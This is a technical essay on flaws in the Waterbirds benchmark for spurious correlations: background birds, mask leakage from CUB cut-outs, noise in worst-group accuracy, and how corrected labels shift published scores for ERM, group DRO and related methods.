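| Landbirds on water | Conflict | 4 | 45 |

In training, about 85% of the images with a waterbird in the background are labeled "waterbird", the same share as for all images with a water background. A network can therefore do well by responding to a waterbird anywhere in the picture, without distinguishing the main bird from one in the background. In the test set, 78% of the images with a waterbird in the background are labeled "landbird". Both percentages hold however many of the scenes contain birds, as long as the script chose scenes at random.

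Training on the four conflicting images can harm the network's performance on other images. Each one shows a real waterbird but trains the network to answer "landbird". The network can memorize these images, or it can learn to give less weight to features of gulls and ducks that it needs to recognize waterbirds elsewhere. As with the mislabeled birds, group DRO and Just Train Twice would probably amplify the effect.

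In testing, each such image affects only its own score, so the 45 conflicting test images could lower a model's accuracy on landbirds on water by at most two points. But those errors are easy to misread, because a model that finds the gull behind the cardinal and answers "waterbird" has recognized a waterbird, yet its answer counts as evidence that it relies on scenery.

Removing images can also make a bird in the background a more reliable cue. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues give an image with both a waterbird and a landbird as their example, and it is unclear whether they also removed images of two waterbirds, where the label is right for both. If they kept those, a waterbird in the background of their corrected training images always goes with the label "waterbird". Removing every image with a second bird would avoid this, as would pasting the affected birds onto new scenes. Their scores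 don't show how much the extra birds matter, because they corrected the mislabeled species at the same time.

### Scenes with both land and water

Some scenes have no stray birds but show both land and water. Places assigns one category to a whole photo, and a photo of a natural lake often includes a shore with trees. The script treats every lake photo as "water", however much forest it shows. The pasted bird may even cover most of the water.

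In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, Ghosal and Li (2023) show Waterbirds images whose backgrounds have features of both land and water. They argue that putting such an image in a single group discards information and can penalize the model too heavily.

This could matter for group DRO because the groups differ so much in size. If a landbird appears in front of a wooded lake shore from the lake category, the image is one of 184 landbirds on water and has a weight of 1/184 in that group's average loss. With a similar photo from a forest category, the image would be one of 3,498 landbirds on land, and its weight within its group would be about 19 times smaller, although the two pictures may look much alike.

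Ghosal and Li replace the fixed groups with probabilities. They first train a network to recognize the background, using a small set of images with known groups. For each training image $i$, this network gives a probability $q_{ig}$ that the image belongs to group $g$. The sum of these probabilities, $\tilde n_g=\sum_i q_{ig}$, takes the place of the group's size, and the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\left\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i q_{ig}\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right\}.$$

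A landbird whose background looks 60% like water and 40% like land now counts as 0.6 of an image in the landbird-on-water group and 0.4 in the landbird-on-land group. The last term corrects for group size, with a strength $C$ that the researchers choose. When every probability is 0 or 1, the method reduces to group DRO with this correction.

On Waterbirds the change made little difference. Worst-group accuracy was 91.0% with probabilities and 90.7% with ordinary group DRO, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. The gain on CelebA was larger, at 1.3 points. The comparison isn't quite equal, because group DRO used the true training groups and the new method had to estimate them.

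Ghosal and Li don't count the ambiguous images, but another of their results suggests that most backgrounds are fairly clear. When they used group labels for only 5% of the validation set, or about 60 images, worst-group accuracy was still 89.2%. If 60 examples are enough to teach a network to tell land scenes from water scenes, probably few of the scenes are ambiguous.

Ambiguous scenes also distort grading less than background birds do. A cardinal in front of a wooded lake is still a landbird, so its label is correct, and the trees make the image easier for a model that relies on scenery. Such scenes tend to raise accuracy slightly in the minority groups, whereas waterbirds in the background lower accuracy for landbirds on water.

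### How the original photo gets into the composite

The cut-out birds can add clues of their own. A mask should include all of the bird and nothing else, but CUB's masks have soft edges, and its documentation has little about how people made them. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes how online workers drew a box around each bird and marked 15 body parts, but it doesn't describe the masks. Caltech's dataset page also omits masks from its list of annotations. The abstract of *Caltech-UCSD Birds 200*, which introduced a smaller first version of the collection in 2010, describes that version's masks as "a rough bird segmentation".

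The soft edges may come from averaging. Wah and colleagues had five workers mark each body part and took the median of their marks. If several workers also outlined each bird and someone averaged the outlines, a pixel that three out of five included would have a mask value of 0.6. Some edges are also soft in the photos themselves, because fine feathers and motion blur produce pixels that are part bird and part sky.

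The pasting formula shows what happens at such an edge. As before, $m_p$ is the mask value at pixel $p$, and $s_p$ is the color of the new scene. The color from the CUB photo is itself a mixture. Let $t_p$ be the share of the pixel that really belongs to the bird, $f_p$ the bird's color and $o_p$ the color of the original background. The composite is then

$$c_p = m_p t_p f_p + m_p(1-t_p)\,o_p + (1-m_p)\,s_p.$$

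The middle term is the original background that leaks into the new image. For example, just outside a duck, where $t_p=0$, a mask value of $m_p=0.4$ gives a pixel that is 40% original pond and 60% new forest. If the mask is too loose and $m_p=1$ there, the pixel is all pond.

Most CUB photos are roughly 500 pixels on each side. On a round bird 200 pixels across, a rim two pixels wide would add 4% to the area of the cut-out. Many networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels, which would shrink the rim to less than a pixel wide, but its color would still affect the pixels along the outline.

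A mask can also include whole objects. According to Wah and colleagues, branches partly hide some of CUB's perched birds, so the mask must either include the branch or leave a gap that the new scene fills. *Weakly Supervised Object Segmentation by Background Conditional Divergence* (2025) shows examples in which a network's masks for CUB birds also captured branches, rocks, wires and cars. Outlines drawn by people are probably better, but a foot wrapped around a twig is hard for anyone to separate cleanly.

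Even a perfect mask would leave some information about the original setting, because it is in the bird's own pixels. A swimming duck has no visible legs, and its body ends in a nearly flat line at the water, which remains when the duck is pasted into a forest. A bird photographed under trees may have a green tint, while one on open water is more often in full daylight.

Some test birds may also have appeared, in their original surroundings, in a network's pretraining data. Caltech warns that CUB shares images with ImageNet, the photo collection on which developers pretrain many networks, including the ResNet-50 models commonly used on Waterbirds. The overlap could make all methods that start from the same network look somewhat better at recognizing birds, but Caltech doesn't give its size.

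### Which traces give the answer away?

A sign of cutting and pasting can help a classifier choose between the two labels only if it is more common with one kind of bird than the other. Many such signs are equally common with both.

| Trace | Could it reveal the type of bird? |
|---|---|
| Rim of the original background | Yes: water around a duck, leaves around a warbler |
| Piece of a branch or rock | Yes, because different birds perch on different things |
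| Flat lower edge and missing legs | Yes, because mainly waterbirds swim |
| Light and tint from the original photo | Perhaps weakly |
| Size and position in the frame | Perhaps, if photographers frame seabirds and songbirds differently |
| Hard outline | Probably not, if the masks are equally good for both types |
| Missing shadow | No, because the script doesn't add shadows for either type |
| Missing reflection | No, because it is missing for both types on water |
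| Bird too large or small for the scene | Probably not by itself |

A rim of real water around a duck comes from the duck's original photo, so unlike the pasted background, it is about equally reliable in all four groups and in every split. If 60% of waterbirds and 3% of landbirds had a visible rim of water, the rim would multiply the odds that a bird is a waterbird by 20 in both the training and test sets. A water background multiplies those odds by 19 in the training set.

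Leakage of this kind would raise worst-group accuracy. Group DRO favors any feature that works in every group, and a rim of pond water around the cut-out bird meets that condition as well as the bird's bill does. A training method could therefore score well by replacing one shortcut with another.

The new background also affects how visible the rim is. Pond water around a duck stands out against a forest but blends into a lake, so visible rims should be more common in the minority groups. In principle, a network could combine the two cues and classify a bird in a forest as a waterbird if it has a visible rim and as a landbird otherwise. Such a complicated rule would help little under ERM, because only 240 training images have a background that doesn't match the bird, but it would help more under methods that give those images more weight.

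Traces that all composites share can't help a network choose a label, but *SpurLens* warns that they may still confuse a model trained on photographs. A network trained on composites may also be less accurate on photographs.

### Do harder edges solve the problem?

In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (May 2026), Zaazou and Thomas made their own composites of CUB birds and Places scenes, and tried to keep "background noise" from bleeding through the birds' soft edges. After resizing the bird and its mask, they set all mask values above 100, on a scale from 0 to 255, to the maximum. They then blurred the mask slightly to smooth the outline.

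This step keeps the new scene from showing through the bird, but it may not do much about the rim. The threshold of 100 out of 255 is 0.39, so a pixel with a mask value of 0.45 goes from 45% CUB photo to 100%. If that pixel lies outside the bird, the threshold lets in more of the original background.

A simple case shows the overall effect. Suppose the mask values fall evenly from 1 to 0 across a band of width $w$, centered on the bird's true edge. At a distance $x$ outside the edge, the value is $1/2-x/w$. The soft mask then lets in as much original background as a solid strip of width

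$$\int_0^{w/2}\left(\frac12-\frac{x}{w}\right)dx=\frac{w}{8}=0.125\,w.$$

With the threshold at 0.39, the composite includes everything out to $x=0.108\,w$ at full strength, which is only about 14% less original background than before. A threshold of 0.5 would remove the rim completely in this idealized case, except for what the final blur brings back. Real masks aren't this regular, and a mask that was already too loose would need a higher threshold.

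Zaazou and Thomas also tested how much mask quality matters. They used their composites to train CLIP, a model that links images and text, to represent a bird the same way on any background, then measured its accuracy on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 91.6% with CUB's masks, 89.9% with the masks enlarged by 15 pixels, 90.5% with the masks shrunk by 21 pixels, and 82.5% when they pasted the whole rectangle around the bird.

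On a bird 200 pixels across, a 15-pixel rim adds about a third to the area, far more than an ordinary soft edge would. Yet it lowered performance by less than two points, about as much as the variation between runs. The rectangles lowered it by nine points, so a large amount of original background clearly did harm. However, the researchers changed only the composites used in this first stage of training, and the Waterbirds images kept their own edges. The results show how well this method works with poor masks, but not whether the rims in Waterbirds help models.

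### Tests on the bird alone

A more direct approach is to remove the background and test a classifier on what remains. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) did this for CUB's original 200-species task in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*. They trained classifiers on CUB photos and tested them on both CUB and the Waterbirds composites. In one version, a separate network located the bird in each image, and the researchers blanked out everything else in both training and testing.

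If the masks were perfect and pasting left no traces, a bird cut from its CUB photo and the same bird cut from its composite would be identical, and so would the two accuracies. They were not:

| Model | CUB photos | Waterbirds composites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, small | 84.4 | 77.3 | 7.1 |
| ConvNeXt, base | 85.7 | 80.1 | 5.6 |
| ConvNeXt, large | 87.4 | 82.8 | 4.6 |
| ViT, small | 87.9 | 84.1 | 3.9 |
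| ViT, base | 90.1 | 86.9 | 3.2 |
| ViT, large | 91.1 | 88.3 | 2.8 |

Accuracies are in percent. Differences are in percentage points and were computed before rounding. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, like ResNet-50, while ViT (vision transformer) divides the image into patches and compares them with one another. In these runs, Aniraj and colleagues trained only the last layer of each model.

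Some of the difference comes from the network that located the birds, because its masks were less accurate on composites. Their Dice score for birds, which is twice the area shared by two masks divided by the sum of their areas, was 96.1% on CUB and 91.8% on Waterbirds. The rest of the difference may come from the pasting, for example where the new scene has mixed with the bird's edge. When Aniraj and colleagues trained all layers of the base ConvNeXt, the difference fell from 5.6 to 3.3 points, so a network can apparently learn to compensate for part of the problem.

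The experiment doesn't isolate segmentation leakage, though. The network that located the birds had learned from CUB's masks, so it probably reproduced any rims of original background those masks include. A duck on a blank background could still have pond water around it. The task also had 200 possible answers instead of two, so the accuracies don't measure how well a rim would separate waterbirds from landbirds.

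Blanking out the background can also distort a test. The base ConvNeXt trained on ordinary photos dropped from 88.0% to 77.5% on CUB when the researchers blanked out the backgrounds, while the large ViT lost only 0.9 points. Some of the loss may reflect missing habitat clues, but Aniraj and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are also more sensitive to artifacts of the masking. A fair test of recognition from the bird alone should therefore use blanked images for both training and testing.

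### How to isolate leakage

A direct experiment would first measure how well the leaked pixels predict the type of bird. Researchers could replace both the bird and the new scene with plain gray, keep only a narrow band along the outline, and train a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They would need corrected labels, and they should average the accuracies for the two types of bird so that guessing scores 50%.

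A high score in this test would not prove leakage, because the band also shows the bird's shape, and a heron is recognizable from its silhouette. The researchers would therefore need to train a second classifier on bands of the same shape filled with a neutral color. If the classifier trained on the real bands scored higher, the difference would come from the pixels in those bands. To check that those pixels belonged to the old background and not to feathers, they would have to draw precise new outlines for at least a sample of the birds.

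The next step would be to test whether networks trained on Waterbirds use this information. The researchers could train models with ERM and group DRO on the released images, then test them on two altered copies of the test set with the same birds and scenes. In one copy, each bird would get a rim from another bird of its own type. In the other, waterbirds would get rims of leaves and landbirds would get rims of water. Both copies disturb the edges, but only the second makes the rim match the wrong class. If worst-group accuracy fell further on the second copy, the difference would measure how strongly the model relies on the rim.

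## How far can a score on the smallest group be trusted?

The training set has 56 images of waterbirds on land. Researchers use another 133 to help choose the network's settings and 642 to measure its accuracy on this group. These numbers are small enough for chance to affect the score at each stage. Different training photos would have produced a different network, different validation photos might have favored a different model, and different test photos would have given a slightly different score. Published error bars usually cover only one of these three sources of variation.

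### The test score

Let $p$ be a model's true accuracy on waterbirds on land, the share it would get right of an endless supply of such images. Each of the $n$ test images then works like the toss of a coin that lands on "right" with probability $p$. One toss has a variance of $p(1-p)$. The variances of independent tosses add up to $np(1-p)$, and turning the number of right answers into a share divides this by $n^2$. The standard error of the measured accuracy is the square root of the result:

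$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For an accuracy of 90% on 642 images, that is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{642}}=0.0118,$$

or about 1.2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the score is accurate to about ±2.3 points. If the worst group is landbirds on water, with 2,255 test images, the standard error is only 0.6 points.

Sagawa and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 91.4% for group DRO, 88.0% for equal sampling of the groups and 63.7% for ERM, with standard errors of 1.1, 1.3 and 1.9 points. The binomial formula gives the same errors for 642 images, the size of each waterbird group in the test set. For 2,255 images, the size of each landbird group, it gives 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0. So either a waterbird group was the worst for all three models, or the researchers used the size of the smallest group throughout.

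The formula assumes that the images are independent, which is only roughly true. The test waterbirds on land come from the 46 species labeled as waterbirds, with about 14 photos each, and a network that misclassifies one grebe will often misclassify others. The formula slightly overstates the uncertainty for new photos of the same species, because the mix of species stays the same. It understates the uncertainty for species that aren't in CUB, perhaps by a lot.

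### Comparing two models

The difference between two independent scores has a standard error $\sqrt2$ times that of either score. At around 90% accuracy, this standard error is 1.7 points, so two scores have to differ by about 3.3 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

However, two models normally take the same test, and the images that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the first model gets right and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and for two models of similar quality its standard error is about

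$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

Two models with 90% accuracy make about 64 errors each. If their errors are unrelated, they share about six, $b+c$ is about 116, and the standard error is 1.7 points as before. If they share 44 errors, $b+c$ is 40, the standard error falls to 1.0 points, and a difference of 1.9 points is significant at the 5% level.

Networks that start from the same pretrained weights and learn from the same photos probably share many errors, so 3.3 points is a stricter requirement than necessary. A test that accounts for those shared errors needs each model's answer to every image, which a table of accuracies doesn't include.

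### Choosing a model with 133 images

The validation set has 133 images of waterbirds on land, so an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 2.6 points and a 95% confidence interval of about ±5 points. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) uses half of the validation set to retrain the last layer of a network and the other half to choose settings. That leaves about 66 waterbirds on land for choosing settings, which widens the interval to ±7 points. If the full validation set were as skewed as the training set, it would have only about 14 of these images. Each image would then change the score by seven points, and the standard error would be eight points.

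This noise doesn't bias the final score, which comes from separate test images, but it makes the choice of model partly a matter of luck. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, both try 16 random combinations of settings for each method. Suppose all 16 gave models with a true accuracy of 90% on waterbirds on land, and the models' errors were unrelated. The highest-scoring model would then get about 94% on the validation images, and a model with a true accuracy of 92% could easily lose to it. After narrowing down the settings, both teams retrain with three new random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in a training run). This protects them from the luck of a single run, but they still use the same 133 validation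 images.

*Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy*, by Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, shows how much worst-group accuracy can depend on the choice of settings. They tried 50 combinations of settings per method, ran each five times, and chose the best of 360 passes through the data at which to stop. The five best ERM combinations had worst-group test accuracies between 79.4% and 85.6%. For group DRO the range was 86.4% to 88.2%, but the combination they selected using the validation images scored 87.1%, so it wasn't the best of the five on the test images.

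Scoring a model on more images helps only if the score still shows when the model does poorly on the smallest group. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method, averaged over Waterbirds and three other datasets. Yang and colleagues had more success choosing models by worst-class accuracy, which is the accuracy on the model's worst class and requires no group labels. In Waterbirds, this measure uses all 266 validation waterbirds instead of only the 133 on land. Those 133 are half the class, so a model that relies on the background still gets a low score.

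Researchers can also skip choosing a stopping point. In an experiment on photos of cats and dogs, Alavi keeps the network from the last of 40 passes. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) train every model to completion. This removes one source of luck but gives up early stopping, one of the two kinds of regularization that made group DRO work well in 2019.

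### The lowest of four noisy scores

Worst-group accuracy has a further problem, which is that noise tends to lower it. Take a model whose true accuracy is exactly 90% in all four groups. Its true worst-group accuracy is 90%, but the measured value will nearly always be lower, because one unlucky group is enough. In symbols, with $\hat a_g$ for the measured accuracy on group $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_g \hat a_g\Big]\;\le\;\min_g \mathbb{E}[\hat a_g].$$

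With the group sizes in Waterbirds, this model would score about 89.0% on the test set on average, and about 87.9% on the smaller validation set.

The downward bias in worst-group accuracy almost disappears when one group is much harder than the rest, because the same group then scores lowest every time. This is the case for a typical ERM model. Robust models have group accuracies that are close together, so the bias lowers their scores by up to one percentage point, and the published scores slightly understate their lead over ERM.

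Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, analyze the same effect in measures of how unequally a model treats groups of people. Using the coin-toss model above, they show that summaries such as the gap between the best and worst group are too large on average, especially when some groups are small. In their example with income data, ordinary measures indicated significant differences between groups, but these disappeared as significant findings after a correction for this bias. They also warn against the bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, because each resample adds more noise and inflates the summary further.

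An appendix to *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) explains that worst-group accuracy drops in expectation as the number of groups grows, and suggests scoring models on several of the worst groups instead of one. Waterbirds has only four groups, which limits this problem. Other datasets also have much smaller groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives the example of diabetes data in which almost half of the groups have fewer than 25 members.

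### Learning from 56 images

The 56 training images of waterbirds on land have to represent 46 species. If the script drew them at random, about 13 of these species probably have no training photo on land, and the others have one or two each. A network may train on only one photo of a pelican in front of a forest.

The network depends heavily on minority images. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports results with and without the 240 minority images, which make up 5% of the training set. Without them, worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4% for ERM and from 82.2% to 27.6% for Group DRO, which can't give extra weight to groups that have no training images.

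Repeated training runs don't show how much the score depends on which 56 waterbirds on land are in the training set. Between runs, Idrissi and colleagues varied the order of the images, the choice of images for methods that discard some, and the starting values of the last layer, but they used the same 56 birds every time. To measure the birds' influence, researchers have to change which ones are in the group.

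With so few examples, a network can memorize the training images without learning to classify new ones from the same group. For group DRO with the strong L2 penalty, Sagawa and colleagues found a gap between training and test accuracy of 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. The model's worst-group test accuracy was 84.6%, which they attribute to the smallest group, waterbirds on land. Together, the 15.4-point gap and the 84.6% accuracy imply that the network classified all 56 of that group's training images correctly but misclassified 15.4% of its test images.

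Group DRO can't correct this on its own, because it uses only training losses. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss as an estimate of its generalization gap, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group. Ghosal and Li later used the same correction for group size. The square root comes from theoretical bounds on overfitting, which typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The added term doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so it would have no effect in ERM, but in group DRO it can change which group has the highest adjusted loss.

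The best setting on the validation set was $C=2$, which adds $2/\sqrt{56}=0.27$ to the loss for waterbirds on land and $2/\sqrt{3498}=0.03$ to the loss for landbirds on land. The two groups therefore count as equal only when the loss for waterbirds on land is 0.23 lower than the loss for landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With $C=4$ the correction was too large, and the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

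A gain of 5.9 points is more than test noise would explain, since noise could account for a difference of only up to 3.6 points between two independent scores at these levels. The adjustment also raised worst-group accuracy on the CelebA face photos, but only by 1.1 points.

### Scarce twice over

Waterbirds on land are rare because only 23.2% of the training birds are waterbirds, and only 5% of those are on land. If the two classes were the same size and the backgrounds still matched 95% of the time, the training set would have 120 waterbirds on land instead of 56.

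Class imbalance also biases a network's answers directly. Alavi works this out for an idealized linear classifier that adds up the evidence from the object, the background and the class frequencies. If a share $\pi$ of the training examples belongs to the smaller class, that class loses

$$\left|\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right|$$

of its margin, the amount by which the evidence favors the right answer. For Waterbirds this is 1.2, about 40% of what a misleading background costs ($\log 19=2.9$).

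Researchers can balance the training data by sampling rare images more often or by discarding common ones. They can do either for the two classes, which requires no group labels, or for the four groups, which does. Idrissi and colleagues tested all four versions on Waterbirds:

| Method | Distinct training images | Group labels in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 4,795 | No | 85.5 ± 1.0 |
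| Just Train Twice | 4,795 | No | 85.6 ± 0.2 |
| Sample both classes equally often | 4,795 | No | 86.1 ± 0.7 |
| Discard landbirds until the classes are equal | 2,226 | No | 82.4 ± 1.7 |
| Sample all groups equally often | 4,795 | Yes | 87.6 ± 1.6 |
| Cut every group to 56 images | 224 | Yes | 89.1 ± 1.1 |
| Group DRO | 4,795 | Yes | 87.1 ± 3.4 |

Accuracies are in percent, with the standard deviation over five runs. The image counts follow from the group sizes.

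The highest score came from training on 224 images, less than 5% of the training set. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either these benchmarks are too easy or the methods that use all the data don't use it well. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) partly explains this for a simple linear classifier. It proves that discarding data to balance the groups can reduce worst-group error when extreme examples are fairly common. Roughly speaking, a large group contains more of these than a small one, and they push the boundary between the classes into the small group's region.

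Discarding landbirds to balance the classes worsened the results. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that the sampling may have missed the rarest images altogether. LaBonte and colleagues (2024) argue, more convincingly, that the larger class has a small group of its own, the landbirds on water, and that cutting the class to about a third also cuts that group from 184 images to about 56. On CelebA, where the larger class has no small group, the same procedure helped.

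As a compromise, LaBonte and colleagues propose discarding only some of the landbirds and then sampling the two classes equally often. ConvNeXt-V2, a newer network, had a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% with two landbirds for every waterbird, compared with 79.9% when they kept all the landbirds.

Class balancing did much better in the 2023 paper by LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar. Retraining only the last layer on class-balanced data gave 92.6%, about the same as the 92.4% they got from deep feature reweighting, which balances the groups. But the retraining images came from the validation set, where each class is already split evenly between the two backgrounds. The researchers point out that methods that train on these images can improve without explicitly balancing the groups. The result therefore doesn't show that balancing the classes is enough when the backgrounds are skewed.

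### How much do ERM scores vary?

ERM is the standard baseline, so its score determines how impressive a new method looks. These are worst-group accuracies for ERM with a pretrained ResNet-50, in percent:

| Source | Accuracy | Spread | Runs behind the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, after tuning | 63.7 | 1.9 | None (calculated from the binomial formula) |
| *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* | 74.9 | 3.3 | 5 |
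| Joshi and colleagues | 80.1 | 0.7 | 3 |
| LaBonte and colleagues (2023), with balanced classes | 81.9 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 1.0 | 5 |

(The fourth model isn't quite comparable, because it also trained on half of the validation images. That roughly doubled the number of waterbirds on land it could learn from.)

The scores span almost 22 points, far more than any of the spreads would suggest. Most of the difference probably comes from the training settings. Sagawa and colleagues used batches of 128 images and tried three strengths of the L2 penalty. Idrissi and colleagues tried batches of between 2 and 128 images, several learning rates and five penalty strengths, and chose batches of four. Their ERM model scored higher than the group DRO model in the 2026 background-swapping paper, which reached 82.2%.

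A new method with a worst-group accuracy of 85% would therefore be 21 points better than the ERM result in the 2019 paper, but no better than the ERM result in Idrissi and colleagues' paper. A comparison is informative only if the same researchers tuned both methods with similar effort.

The spreads are also uncertain. The true standard deviation could plausibly be almost three times the printed one with five runs, and six times with three runs. For example, Idrissi and colleagues report a spread of 0.2 points for Just Train Twice, about one test image, while Joshi and colleagues report 3.5 points.

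A small spread between runs also doesn't mean that a score is accurate to that degree, because every run uses the same test images. If $s$ is the standard deviation between $k$ runs, a fair estimate of the standard error of their mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{s^2}{k}}.$$

Averaging over more training runs reduces the error due to variation between runs, but not the sampling error from having few test images. For Just Train Twice, which scores 85.6%, the sampling error alone is 1.4 points, seven times the reported spread. These figures leave out the effect of wrong labels in the test set, which more runs don't change either.

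### Which differences exceed the noise?

The table below compares published differences in worst-group accuracy with the minimum difference needed to exceed test noise alone. That minimum holds if the worst group has 642 images and the two scores are independent.

| Comparison | Source | Difference | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO over ERM | Sagawa and colleagues | 27.7 | 4.3 |
| Equal sampling of groups over ERM | Joshi and colleagues | 8.0 | 4.0 |
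| Group DRO over ERM | *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* | 7.3 | 4.5 |
| Groups cut to 56 images over ERM | Idrissi and colleagues | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Group DRO over equal sampling of groups | Sagawa and colleagues | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Equal sampling of groups over group DRO | Joshi and colleagues | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Groups cut to 56 images over group DRO | Idrissi and colleagues | 2.0 | 3.5 |
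| Partial over no discarding of landbirds | LaBonte and colleagues (2024) | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| Class-balanced retraining over deep feature reweighting | LaBonte and colleagues (2023) | 0.2 | 2.9 |

The first three differences are clearly real for these models, even after allowing for variation between runs. Training with group labels helps compared with an ordinary ERM baseline, but its advantage over the well-tuned baseline of Idrissi and colleagues is small enough to be borderline. An image-by-image comparison might well confirm that advantage, since the two methods probably share many errors.

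Most differences among the robust methods are too small to trust. The last difference in the table amounts to about one test image. On Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues found no significant difference between group DRO and the two ways of balancing the groups. Their test accounts only for variation between runs, so including the noise from the small number of test images would make the methods harder to tell apart.

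Group DRO's lead over equal sampling in the 2019 paper just passes the threshold, but the calculation leaves out variation between training runs. Idrissi and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 3.4 points between runs of group DRO, as large as the lead itself. Equal sampling beat group DRO by 0.5 points in their experiments and by 2.4 points in those of Joshi and colleagues.

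## How do scores change when the errors are corrected?

Two teams have retrained models on Waterbirds after fixing the "tern" labels. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, who also removed images with extra birds, report that ERM's worst-group accuracy rose by about 20 points. Jo and colleagues corrected only the labels and report gains of about 4 points for two robust methods. The 20-point rise comes from comparing models trained by two different teams, and the corrections probably explain only a small part of it.

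### What relabeling does to the groups

If a researcher corrects a label but keeps the composite, the image moves to another group. A western meadowlark pasted onto a lake leaves the waterbirds on water and joins the landbirds on water. With about 72 mislabeled images in the training set and 90 in the test set, the groups change roughly as follows:

| Group | Training, released | Training, corrected | Test, released | Test, corrected |
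|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 3,502 | 2,255 | 2,300 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 252 | 2,255 | 2,300 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 52 | 642 | 597 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 989 | 642 | 597 |

Correcting the errors increases the number of training landbirds on water by more than a third, raising their share of all training landbirds from 5.0% to 6.7%. The corrected training set therefore has a slightly weaker spurious correlation as well as cleaner labels, and both changes should make it easier to learn from.

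In the test set, the correction changes which answers count as right. Suppose a model has an accuracy of $a$ on the 642 released images of waterbirds on land, which means $642a$ right answers. Only 597 of those images stay in the group, and the model can't have more than $642a$ right answers among them. If nobody retrains the model, its corrected accuracy $a'$ on this group is therefore at most

$$a' \;\le\; \frac{642}{597}\,a \;=\; 1.075\,a.$$

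For example, a model that scores 90% can rise to 96.8% at most. Retraining on the corrected labels produces a different model, which could exceed this limit.

### The 20-point rise for ERM

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues corrected the dataset while testing their own training method, MaskTune. The method starts with a network fully trained with ERM and computes a heat map of how much each part of a training image contributed to the network's answer. It blanks out the parts that score more than two standard deviations above the image's mean, then trains the network for one more pass on the masked images. If the network had been relying on the water, it now has to use something else, ideally the bird. MaskTune needs no group labels, even for validation.

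These are their results on the corrected data, with a ResNet-50:

| Method | Group labels | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 80.8 ± 1.3 | 94.0 ± 0.2 |
| MaskTune | None | 86.4 ± 1.9 | 93.0 ± 0.7 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 89.3 ± 3.1 | 94.4 ± 0.7 |

They write that ERM's worst-group accuracy increased to 80.8% from the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported. However, they didn't train an ERM model on the released data themselves, so the new labels, the removed images and a different training run could all have contributed to the increase.

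By the limit above, if waterbirds on land were the worst group, a model that scored 80.8% on corrected labels would have scored at least 80.8/1.075 = 75.1% on the released ones. Errors in the test labels therefore leave at least 15 of the 20 points unexplained.

Removing images with extra birds is unlikely to explain the gap. A model with 60% accuracy correctly classifies about 385 waterbirds on land. To raise its accuracy to 80.8% without retraining, the researchers would have had to remove about 120 of the 597 correctly labeled images, all of them ones the model got wrong. The backgrounds in this group are forests, where a second bird is usually hard to see, so they are unlikely to have removed a fifth of the group.

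Cleaner training data may have helped too, but Joshi and colleagues came within a point of 80.8% on the released data, and Idrissi and colleagues scored almost five points higher. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists a lower score for ERM, 69.1%.

The average accuracies also suggest that something besides the data changed. ERM averaged 97.3% in the 2019 paper and 94.0% on the corrected dataset, although correcting errors should raise the average. Either the new training settings lowered accuracy on the large groups while raising it on the small ones, or the two papers calculate the average differently. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues give learning rates and training lengths for their other datasets with spurious features, but not for Waterbirds.

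The same comparison for group DRO, whose best score in 2019 was 91.4%, leads to the absurd conclusion that the corrections made the method two points worse.

A proper test would train an ERM model with identical settings on each of four versions of the data: the released one, one with corrected labels, one without the extra birds, and one with both changes. Scoring the model trained on the released version against the corrected test labels would then separate the effect of correcting the test labels from the effect of correcting the training data. Most of the work is already done, because Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues offer their corrected dataset as a download.

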